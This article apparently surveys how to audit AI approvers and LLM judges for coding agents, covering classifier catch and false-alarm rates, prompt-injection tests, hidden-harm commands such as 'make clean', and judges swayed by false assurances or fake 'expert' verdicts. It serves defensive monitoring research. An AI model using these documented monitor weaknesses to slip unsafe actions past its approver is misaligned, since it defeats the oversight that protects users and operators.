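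That gives a d' just below zero, because the classifier approved a slightly higher share of the unsafe actions than of the safe ones. Its overall approval rate was only about 70%. An auditor looking for suspiciously high approval rates would have passed over this log and flagged the one from ordinary traffic, where the classifier performed much better. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and do not think it contradicts Anthropic's 17%. They tested the version available in early April 2026, before Anthropic changed the model and gave the classifier more context.

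An approver may also fail because it cannot see the danger. For example, "make clean" deletes whatever a project's build file specifies, which could be temporary files or the source code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged a file, and paired each with a safe twin that had the same request and command but harmless code behind it. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as its classifier. It blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the safe twins, so its d' was 0.

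Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, which used the same model. Caper runs each command in a sandbox, shows the approver what changed, and undoes the command if the approver blocks it. Inside Claude Code, it blocked 62.7% of the harmful commands and 2.0% of their safe twins. In Wu and colleagues' own test setup, the figures were 84.3% and 1.0%, for a d' of about 3.3. Without the report of effects, Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It had become strict but still couldn't distinguish harmful commands from safe ones. An approver can therefore have a d' of 0 even if it reads everything it receives, because it receives too little information.

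Improvements are hard to interpret when a company publishes only one of the two rates. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to strengthen auto mode. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Apollo had held back, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test. If d' had stayed the same and the classifier had only flagged actions more readily, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would have risen to about 0.9%. Anthropic says it gave the classifier more context about its environment, which could well have improved d' too, but the miss rates alone are not enough to confirm this.

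Tests of a whole product can be even less informative about its approver. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded against the Claude models it tested in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Claude models with permission checks turned off, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. In Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. This suggests that the reviewer stopped many attacks, although full access also removes the sandbox.

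### Why overrides mostly concern denials

Few requests in a log are ever labeled safe or unsafe, and the approver's verdict affects which ones are. This is the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses bail as an example. When a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes this problem to the data coming from the same decision system that the evaluators want to improve.

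Nobody sees what a blocked command would have done, just as nobody sees what a person would have done if the judge had released them. An approved command runs, but its harm enters the record only if someone notices it and connects it to the approval. Users learn of a denial almost immediately, and Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* and OpenAI's guide to Auto-review both describe a list of recent denials from which they can retry the action. Neither guide describes a similar list of approvals that users can reverse. The override record therefore tends to collect complaints about false alarms and miss wrong approvals.

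An override rate near zero is ambiguous, even when people look for wrong approvals. At a base rate of 0.1%, auto mode's March figures imply that about 17 in 100,000 approvals are mistakes, so the override rate for approvals would be 0.017% even if people found and reversed every mistake. It would also be near zero if nobody looked, or if people repaired the damage without recording an override. The same figures imply that 83% of denials are false alarms, so a high override rate for denials would be compatible with a good approver. An auditor should never combine overrides of approvals and denials into one rate.

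Operators can recover some of the missing labels by using approvers that differ in strictness. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduced "contraction", a method that uses such differences between human decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that assigning cases at random helps because a case that one decision-maker turned down might have been approved by another.

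Suppose an operator randomly sends 100,000 requests to a strict approver and 100,000 to a lenient one. The strict approver allows 97,000, of which 20 prove harmful. The lenient one allows 99,000, of which 50 prove harmful. Since the two sets of requests should be alike, the strict approver's 2,000 additional denials probably prevented about 30 harmful actions and blocked about 1,970 harmless ones. This estimate assumes that the lenient approver allows everything the strict one would. The comparison doesn't cover requests that both would deny or harm that nobody noticed, and the operator has to accept some extra harm to run it.

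### Comparing rates between groups

An auditor with an ordinary log can at least check whether verdicts vary with the kind of request. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports such a check on 102,887 medication alerts in a Korean emergency department. Physicians overrode 63.8% of the alerts, meaning they went ahead despite the warning. The override rate was 57.1% for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill. It was 65.3% for dosage alerts and 51.9% for allergy alerts, and junior doctors overrode alerts more often than senior ones.

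These differences suggest that at least some physicians were responding to the patient or the alert, but they don't show that the overrides were right. The alerts appeared as a line of text in the order form, and Yoo and colleagues counted an override whenever the physician completed the order without making the relevant change. Some physicians may never have read the alert, and the log could not distinguish them from those who read it and disagreed.

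Comparing an approver's denial rates for routine and risky requests can reveal a difference that the overall approval rate doesn't show. Suppose that, of 10,000 requests, 9,500 are routine and 500 involve deletions or production systems. One approver might deny 0.1% of the routine requests and 8% of the risky ones, or about 50 in all. Another might deny 0.5% of each group, also 50 in all. Both approve 99.5% of requests, but the first denies 40 of the risky ones and the second only 2 or 3.

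The auditor has to sort the requests by risk without using the approver's own ratings. Codex's reviewer, for instance, has to deny anything it rates as a critical risk, so denials would rise with its ratings even if the ratings were poor. Sorting by the text of the command avoids this problem, but an approver that blocked every command containing the word "delete" would also show a steep rise in denials. A denial rate that stays flat across clearly different levels of risk is a reason to investigate, but a rising rate shows only that the approver responds to something correlated with risk.

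Approval rates are also hard to compare between reviewers who handle different kinds of request. If one handles database changes and another handles test runs, their rates should differ. The auditor would need to compare reviewers on the same kinds of request, or assign requests at random.

### Do fixed thresholds work?

Some practitioners recommend a fixed cutoff instead. Under one rule of thumb, an override rate below 2% to 5% may be a sign of automation bias. The vendor Kovrr thinks that if reviewers almost never override the model, either the model is flawless or nobody is really reviewing it. The newsletter AI Boardroom Brief advises executives to suspect rubber-stamping when people approve close to 99% of AI outputs.

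These tests are meant for people reviewing AI output, but the same arithmetic applies to an automated approver. A perfect approver denies all unsafe requests and no others, so its denial rate equals the share of requests that are unsafe. If that share is 0.1%, it approves 99.9% of requests and fails every test. An approver that caught 83% of those unsafe requests would have to deny about 1.9% of safe requests to reach a 2% denial rate, and about 24 in every 25 of its denials would be mistakes.

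A low denial rate is strong evidence that an approver is missing unsafe requests when the auditor knows from another source that such requests are common. The share of unsafe requests that the approver catches can't exceed the denial rate divided by the share of all requests that are unsafe. If an independent check of a sample found that 5% of requests were unsafe, an approver that denied 1% of all requests could have caught at most a fifth of the unsafe ones.

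Published results show no consistent link between denying many requests and catching the dangerous ones:

| Approver | Requests denied | Unsafe requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| People using Claude Code (Anthropic) | 3% of everyday prompts | 13.6%, in the study of paid testers |
| Auto mode, March 2026 (Anthropic) | 0.4% of safe actions | 83% |
| Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | 0.9% of user-approved requests | 90.3% of overeager actions |
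| Auto mode on ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | About 30% | 29.7% |
| TS-Guard on hidden harm (Wu and colleagues) | 38.9% | 8.8% |
| Caper on hidden harm (Wu and colleagues) | 12.8% | 84.3% |

In the first three rows, the two rates come from different sets of requests. The last two rows come from the same benchmark, where TS-Guard, a model that scores the risk of proposed actions, blocked three times the share of commands that Caper did but rarely blocked the ones that did the damage. A rule that flags any reviewer blocking less than 2% of requests would clear the people in the first row and flag auto mode in the second. Yet when Anthropic tested both on the same dangerous commands, auto mode caught far more of them than the people did.

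A change in the approval rate can also have several causes. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Users may have become more careless, or Claude Code may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. The mix of prompts was also changing. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. These rules mostly remove routine commands from the count, which should lower the approval rate among the remaining prompts.

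## Do AI approvers defer to what they are shown, as people do?

An AI approver could also show automation bias by accepting without checking the material it receives about a request, such as the agent's account of its own work, a report from another tool or an earlier reviewer's verdict.

Four studies give some idea of how much this material matters, although none tested a permission approver. Their reviewers were language models that looked for security flaws in code, graded feedback to students, judged whether an agent had finished its task, or checked restaurant recommendations.

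### False assurances and false alarms

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied models that audit code with notes from a static analyzer, a program that inspects code without running it. They ran 16,572 audits on 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, using eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. Each pair contained a function with a security flaw and the same function after programmers had fixed it. The model had to call each function vulnerable or safe.

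Liu and Gao kept the code the same and changed only the notes. Some audits had no notes and some had true ones. In others, a vulnerable function came with a false assurance, for example that line 12 checks a number before the program uses it, when line 12 contained only "return -1". A fixed function could come with a false alarm that a check added by the fix was missing. They wrote the false notes so that anyone could refute them by reading the function.

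Showing all the true notes changed accuracy by only about 2 points, which could be chance. False assurances had a larger effect. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. The drop was 19 points for both Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and deepseek-chat correctly cleared more of the fixed functions with a false alarm (79%) than with true notes (67%).

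The models' written answers suggest a reason. Given a false alarm that a check was missing, the models typically looked at the line, found the check and dismissed the note, but they more often repeated a false assurance as fact and moved on. For example, deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms, compared with at least 28% of the false assurances.

False assurances might also be harder to refute, since showing that something is absent takes more work than finding it. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually catch a false assurance but often hadn't checked. Difficulty may still explain part of the gap. In 57 pairs that had both kinds of false note, deepseek-chat refuted every false claim for 48 of the fixed functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

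### How to measure deference

When a model flags almost everything, its deference may not show up in its accuracy, because false notes can change few of its verdicts. Alibaba's qwen-plus called 77% of functions vulnerable when it had true notes. False assurances barely changed its detection rate on the first set of functions, where it was 88% with true notes and 87% with false assurances, but they cut it from 89% to 78% on a later set.

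Liu and Gao therefore measured how far a false note moves verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Here P is the share of functions that receive the verdict. The first line uses only vulnerable functions and the second only fixed ones. Suppose a model calls 25% of vulnerable functions safe with true notes and 36% with false assurances. Its assurance shift is +0.11. If it calls 33% of fixed functions vulnerable with true notes and 21% with false alarms, its alarm shift is −0.12, so the false alarms made it less likely to call fixed functions vulnerable. The asymmetry is 0.23. A model that followed both kinds of false note equally would score 0.

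Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they wrote down a prediction before running seven new models. The mean asymmetry was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive for six of the seven. The exception, Kimi K2.6, called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes. Liu and Gao did not share the prediction until they had the data, so readers cannot verify when it was written.

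### Why a separate check beat an instruction

Changing the prompt may reduce this deference, but the evidence is weak. When Liu and Gao reworded each assurance as a claim "to verify", deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On new functions, the same wording raised it only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Liu and Gao had chosen this method as the best of four on the same 83 functions they used to measure its benefit, so the first result was probably partly luck. False assurances also lowered detection less on the new functions, which left less to recover. An operator who tunes an approver's prompt on a few dozen past incidents, then tests it on the same incidents, could easily overestimate the benefit in the same way.

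Liu and Gao also tried printing the cited line next to each note. This didn't help, even though the line contradicted the false notes.

It worked better to make a separate call to the model just to check each claim against the code and quote the deciding line. The auditing model then received the claims that survived, plus a list of those the code contradicted. Liu and Gao settled on this design before trying it on 300 new pairs. Deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Qwen-plus's rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. In earlier trials with deepseek-chat, listing the refuted claims had raised detection by 13 points, compared with 6 for silently removing them.

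The method doubles the number of calls. To use it for command approvals, an operator could have a separate call check an agent's statement, such as "these branches are already merged", against the repository and give the approver the result.

### Judges that accept almost everything

A model may accept bad work even without a misleading note. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias.

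Overall accuracy would be high even for a judge that accepted most invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and rejected 25% of invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time, and one that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

The first judge would have a d' of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 1.2, so it would be poor at spotting errors and strongly biased towards acceptance. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more invalid feedback than any other judge (53.5%), but it also accepted the least valid feedback (83.8%). Its d' also works out at about 1.1. It was stricter than a typical judge but apparently no better at telling good feedback from bad.

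The simpler of the two remedies Jain and colleagues tried is a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past every judge, so no voting rule could have caught them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated verifiers, reports a similar limit for newer models, with the errors of nine frontier judges overlapping so much that their votes are equivalent to about two independent ones.

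The other remedy estimates how much bad work got through without identifying it. If a share g of a model's outputs is valid, a judge should accept this share of them:

share accepted = g × (acceptance rate for valid outputs) + (1 − g) × (acceptance rate for invalid outputs)

Suppose human labels show that a judge accepts 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones, and it accepts 94% of a new model's outputs. If g is the share of the new model's outputs that are valid, then 0.94 = 0.96g + 0.75(1 − g), so g is about 0.905. About 9.5% of the outputs are invalid, although the judge rejected only 6%.

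Jain and colleagues fitted this equation to all 14 writers and 14 judges at once, using the human labels as anchors. With labels for five of the writers, the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage points on average, less than half the error of the best minority veto. With no labels, it was 15.8 percentage points. The method assumes that a judge's two acceptance rates stay the same whichever model wrote the output.

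It would be hard to use on a permission log, where unsafe requests may be very rare. With auto mode's March catch rate of 83%, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and 0.1% of requests unsafe, the approver would deny 0.48% of requests. If its real false-alarm rate were 0.3%, the same denial rate would imply that 0.22% of requests were unsafe. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would therefore more than double the estimated share of unsafe requests.

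### Do newer judges still accept too much?

The newest models in that study were from the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 families, which are now several generations old. Evidence on their successors is mixed.

Some recent AI judges still accept too much bad work. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on charts that models reproduced by writing code, the open-source judge LLaVA-Critic-R1 accepted 98.1% of the good reproductions but rejected only 9.4% of the bad ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors were wrong acceptances.

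Other model judges wrongly reject more often than they wrongly accept. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which compares model judges with legal experts, GPT-5.4 made slightly more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances, and the Claude and Gemini judges made more than three times as many.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, as judges of answers to 600 difficult questions. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but they were shown the correct answer, which an approver never has. The share of their errors that were wrong acceptances differed by up to 56 points between models. A detailed prompt lowered that share by 29 points. Operators therefore can't infer from a model's age or general ability whether it will approve too much. They have to measure this with their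 own prompts and requests.

An approver's recent history may matter too. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three small open models check solutions to math problems. In some runs, the context included an earlier exchange in which the model had checked a different solution and then been asked to repair it. False alarms were 2.8 to 11.5 points lower in these runs than in runs with an unrelated exchange of similar length, and they fell with all three models and all five prompt wordings. The criterion moved towards acceptance, with no detectable change in d'. If OpenAI's November change to Codex carries one review over into the next, auditors would have a reason to compare verdicts from before and after the change.

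### When an "expert" has already decided

The reviewers in these studies mostly judged text. Many newer reviewers can also run code, query databases and open files, which should make them harder to mislead. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four such reviewers on about 980 records of agents at work. The reviewers had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and automatic tests supplied the right answer.

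Each judge first reviewed a record three times, and Brown and colleagues took the majority verdict. The judge then reviewed it three more times with a false note in its instructions that an expert had examined the work and reached the opposite verdict.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
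| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 75.1% |

The note always contradicted the judge, so it pointed toward the correct verdict whenever the judge had been wrong. All four judges changed wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones, which suggests that the evidence still had some influence. But they had started with far more correct verdicts than wrong ones, so three of the four became less accurate overall. If the note had appeared only where the judge was right, as an attacker might arrange, Opus 4.7's accuracy would have fallen to 47%.

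Sonnet 4.6's good result may not carry over to other work. The model was also the agent in two of the five task sets, including the largest, and models tend to favor their own family's output.

In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, both with and without the note. Without the note, it passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it wrote that it would "defer to the expert's judgment" and failed the work with a confidence of 0.70. Brown and colleagues call this over-trust. A panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, compared each overturned verdict with the judge's original review. The panel attributed 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's to over-trust. In the remaining cases, the judge had invented a reason or stopped investigating too early.

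The Claude judges reversed correct verdicts slightly more often in reviews where they took more investigative steps. Brown and colleagues did not control how long the judges worked, so this may be because difficult cases need more steps and are also easier to get wrong.

About a third of the helpful reversals came from better investigation. In one, an agent had claimed that a director's published list of favorite films included *Fanny and Alexander*. The website blocked automated visitors, and the judge without the note assumed the claim was true. The judge with the note found an archived copy of the list and saw that the film wasn't on it. In another 29% of the helpful reversals, the judge deferred to a note that happened to be right, and in the rest it reinterpreted evidence it already had.

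Warning Sonnet in its instructions not to defer to earlier verdicts cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what the false note would look like, so it might work less well against something they didn't expect.

### When a longer account raises suspicion

An account of careful work can also make a reviewer more suspicious. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements. The recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement. When it broke one, a customer review on the page always revealed the violation.

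Chen and colleagues varied the assistant's account of how it had reached its recommendation. The assistant gave no account, a four-step summary, a detailed walk through each requirement, or a detailed account that explicitly claimed it had double-checked one of the requirements. When the recommendation was wrong, it broke the requirement that the assistant claimed to have double-checked. In half the conditions, each customer review also carried a label naming its restaurant.

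Across 4,551 judgments, the models caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail, and 98% of those rejections named the requirement that had actually been broken. But some models also rejected more correct recommendations as the account grew:

| Model | False alarms with no account | False alarms with the longest account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
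| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 30% |

These figures come from the conditions without labels. The rise for the two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance. Averaged over all five models, d' stayed between about 2.4 and 2.7 while the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58, so the models became more likely to reject without becoming worse at telling correct from incorrect.

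A longer account contains more claims, so a reviewer that tries to confirm them all will fail more often. About 60% of the false alarms included a complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a customer review described. Labeling the reviews eliminated this complaint and lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's false-alarm rate with the longest account from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, the three open-weight models rejected more correct work as the account grew, partly because they treated unconfirmed requirements as violated.

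### Why the studies disagree

Whether reviewers deferred depended partly on how easily they could see the evidence against a claim. In the restaurant tasks, every wrong recommendation contradicted a sentence on the page. Liu and Gao's models also had all the information they needed, but they had to notice that a check was missing, and a false assurance gave them a reason not to look for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test hidden errors, so their result offers little reassurance about commands like "make clean", where the danger is in a file the approver may never see.

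Visible evidence isn't always enough, however. Brown and colleagues' judges often found the decisive facts and deferred anyway.

Models also respond differently to false alarms and false assurances, but which sways them more differed between studies. Liu and Gao's models resisted false alarms and accepted false assurances. In four of Brown and colleagues' five sets of tasks, false notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success did (53% against 14% in web research, for example). The results may differ because Liu and Gao's alarms were specific. A model can refute "this check is missing" by pointing to the check. A note that an expert found "some" requirements unmet gives the judge nothing definite to refute, and a judge that looks for a fault can usually find something debatable. Neither study tested this explanation.

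Susceptibility also varies greatly between models, and a model that one kind of influence hardly affects may be swayed by another. Longer accounts had little effect on Claude Opus 4.7 in the restaurant tasks, yet it changed correct verdicts more often than any other judge when an "expert" disagreed. Newer models are not clearly less susceptible. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares judges on twelve tests of bias, most of which add a cue that should not affect the verdict. GPT-4o changed 8.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce, and the median judge from 2026 changed 9.7.

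### What each pattern would look like in a log

To look for any of this, an auditor needs a record of what the approver was shown as well as what it decided. If the log contains only the command and the verdict, the auditor can't tell whether a reassuring message came with the request. Claude Code's classifier does not receive the agent's prose, so reassurance would have to come from elsewhere, such as the user's messages or the project's standing instructions.

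| Pattern | What the log might show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in assurances | More approvals when the agent states that it has checked something, with reasoning that repeats the statement and cites no evidence | The agent did check, and the action was safe |
| Agreeableness | Few denials of any kind of request, and approvals of planted unsafe ones | Without planted cases, a low base rate looks the same |
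| Deference to an earlier verdict | Verdicts that match an earlier reviewer's, with reasoning that supports the opposite verdict | The earlier reviewer knew something the approver didn't |
| Suspicion of long accounts | More denials as the agent's account gets longer, with reasons such as "not confirmed", and more users overriding them | Agents may write more about risky actions |

Deference to an earlier verdict is probably the easiest of these to find in saved reasoning, because the approver may write down the evidence and then contradict it in its own verdict. If that verdict is an approval, this is a hidden conflict. Trust in an assurance can be much harder to find, because an approver that never looked for the missing check has no contrary evidence to report. Its reasoning may be short, confident and consistent with its verdict.

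## What can the time taken to decide reveal?

People usually take longer over close calls than over obvious ones. A reviewer who spends the same time on a test run as on the deletion of a production database may not be evaluating either request. AI approvers can show a similar pattern, but the number of tokens they generate measures their effort better than the time they take.

### Why close calls take people longer

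Psychologists often explain response times with the drift-diffusion model, which Ratcliff proposed for choices between two options. A person gathers noisy evidence bit by bit until the total reaches one of two thresholds, such as "approve" or "deny". Four quantities determine how long this takes and which threshold the person reaches:

- The drift rate is how strongly the evidence favors one option. It is high in a clear case and near zero in a close call.
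- The distance between the thresholds is the person's caution.
- The starting point is their bias. As *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders* explains, a person who starts closer to one option needs less evidence to choose it.
- The non-decision time covers everything else, such as reading the request and pressing the button.

The observed response time is the decision time plus the non-decision time. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* notes that a drift rate near zero produces long response times and near-chance accuracy, and that closer thresholds produce faster answers with more errors.

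If the starting point is midway and the noise is set to 1, the average decision time and the share of correct decisions are:

decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2)

share correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−av))

Here a is the distance between the thresholds and v is the drift rate. With invented values, the formulas give:

| | Clear case (v = 2) | Close call (v = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious reviewer (a = 2) | 0.48 seconds, 98% correct | 0.99 seconds, 60% correct |
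| Hasty reviewer (a = 1) | 0.19 seconds, 88% correct | 0.25 seconds, 55% correct |

The cautious reviewer takes half a second longer over the close call than over the clear one, while the hasty reviewer takes only 0.06 seconds longer. Haste therefore makes decision times more similar across cases, as well as shorter.

Bias can have a large effect too. Suppose the evidence moderately favors denial, with a drift rate of 0.5 towards "deny". A cautious reviewer who starts midway between "deny" and "approve" wrongly approves 27% of such requests. One who starts nine-tenths of the way to "approve" wrongly approves 79%.

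A reviewer who reads a request in full must take at least as long to respond as it takes to read it. *Slower Perception Followed by Faster Lexical Decision in Longer Words* counts the time spent perceiving a word as non-decision time. Someone who reads four words a second needs five seconds to read a 20-word request, so an answer after one second cannot have followed a full reading, although the reviewer may have recognized a familiar command. The same reasoning made the sub-second hospital dismissals and Cigna's 1.2-second average look suspicious. A long response time is weaker evidence that the reviewer read the request, because they may have been doing something else.

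### What makes up a model's response time

A language model's response time has different parts:

response time = waiting + processing new input + generating output

A request may first wait in a queue for a free server. The model then processes the input, which takes longer for a long transcript. If the server has recently processed the same text, it can reuse the stored results (caching). Finally, the model generates its output one token at a time, so a verdict with 300 tokens of reasoning takes much longer to write than a bare "no". Any checks the approver runs itself also add time.

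Suppose a server processes 10,000 input tokens a second and generates 100 output tokens a second. An approver on this server reviews a 20,000-token transcript under three conditions:

| Review | Waiting | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, quiet server, all but 500 input tokens cached | 0.1 s | 0.05 s | 0.01 s | 0.16 s |
| One token, busy server, nothing cached | 3 s | 2 s | 0.01 s | 5.01 s |
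| 300 tokens of reasoning, quiet server, all but 500 input tokens cached | 0.1 s | 0.05 s | 3 s | 3.15 s |

The reasoned review takes almost two seconds less than the slower of the two one-token reviews. An auditor who judged effort by time taken would wrongly conclude that the one-token review involved more effort.

Real models show the same problem. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 generated about 2,200 tokens per question in 67.6 seconds. DeepSeek R1 generated about 9,800, over four times as many, but took only a third longer.

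Auto mode's first check outputs one token for every action, so its speed and token count can't show whether it judged the action. Anthropic says almost all of the second check's input is already cached, so most of its extra time should come from writing out its reasoning. A slow approval in auto mode may therefore mean only that the first check flagged the action.

Queues, caching and hardware don't affect the number of reasoning tokens, but the model and its reasoning setting do. Models split text into tokens differently, and operators can often choose how much a model reasons. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much on the "low" setting as on "minimal", and over 100 times as much on "medium". Auditors should therefore compare token counts only within one model version and one reasoning setting.

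### Does reasoning length track difficulty?

Token counts are useful to an auditor only if a model reasons longer when a decision is harder. De Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues tested this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They gave the same problems to people and to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed the people but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on how much reasoning it does.

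The published study covered seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with colored grids. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports the study's main results for DeepSeek-R1. Within a kind of problem, the correlation between people's response times and the length of the model's reasoning averaged 0.57, where 0 is no match and 1 is a perfect match. Across kinds it was 0.97, but that figure is based on only seven points.

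Those problems had right answers, whereas an approver often has to judge how far a vague instruction extends. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) describes a task closer to this. In the study, 1,854 people and six reasoning models judged the same pairs of invented social media posts, choosing which post was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Some pairs were harder because both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, so the slur could not settle the choice. People took 31% longer over these pairs, and the models generated between 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B) more reasoning tokens.

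For single decisions, the correlation between people's times and the models' token counts was 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging over random groups did not raise it, so the improvement came from grouping similar cases. An auditor should therefore compare kinds of request, such as deletions and test runs, and give little weight to one short trace.

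Longer inputs also take longer to read. In Arthur (2026), *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, 120 people chose the more likely of two explanations for events in short stories, with 160 items in all. Item length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times. After Arthur removed the effect of length, the correlations between people's times and the token counts of seven reasoning models were between 0.23 and 0.55. A single run was a noisy measure, and averaging 25 runs at a more random sampling setting raised GPT-OSS-20B's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55.

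Evidence from newer models supports the same conclusion, though it includes no human comparison. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, tested 22 models, many at several reasoning settings, on 820 problems. The average number of tokens per problem, including the input, rose roughly exponentially with difficulty.

On some tasks, models' token counts don't match people's response times. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) used data from Italian speakers who had judged whether invented words were close in meaning to real ones. DeepSeek-R1's token counts had no significant correlation with people's response times. Those of OpenAI's o4-mini had a significant correlation in only one of four comparisons, which could easily be chance. Each experiment had only 50 items, so a weak match could have gone unnoticed. The models also agreed with people's choices only slightly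 more often than chance, if at all, so they may have missed the cues that made some items easy and others hard for people.

An approver might have the same problem. If it cannot detect that "make clean" will delete source code, it has no reason to spend longer on that command than on a harmless one.

Researchers also disagree about why reasoning length tracks difficulty. Hu and Wang recount that Vankov and colleagues found long reasoning even for "2 + 2" and suggested that models had learned to be verbose. Other critics doubt that the written reasoning reflects the model's actual computation. An auditor can use the length without settling this, provided it varies with difficulty.

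A model's training may affect whether it reasons longer about riskier requests. Hu and Wang tested distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model's reasoning. The length of these models' reasoning had an average correlation of 0.34 with people's response times, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. An operator who uses a distilled model as a cheap approver should expect a weaker link between risk and reasoning length than in the larger model, even if the distilled model's verdicts are good.

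### Do long traces mean careful decisions?

A long trace may mean the model is struggling. Zellinger and Thomson gave three models 500 of the hardest questions from a mathematics test and sent the questions with the longest outputs to an imaginary expert who was always right. Sending the expert 7.5% of the questions cut Qwen3's error rate on the rest from about 3% to under 1%. Sending 20% raised accuracy for DeepSeek R1 from 94% to 97%. The method did not improve results for o3, which Zellinger and Thomson tentatively attribute to how OpenAI had optimized its reasoning.

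These models date from 2025, but newer studies still find that wrong answers tend to have longer traces. *U-Space* (2026) found that the typical trace length for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times that for right answers on four tests. The lengths overlapped too much to identify individual errors.

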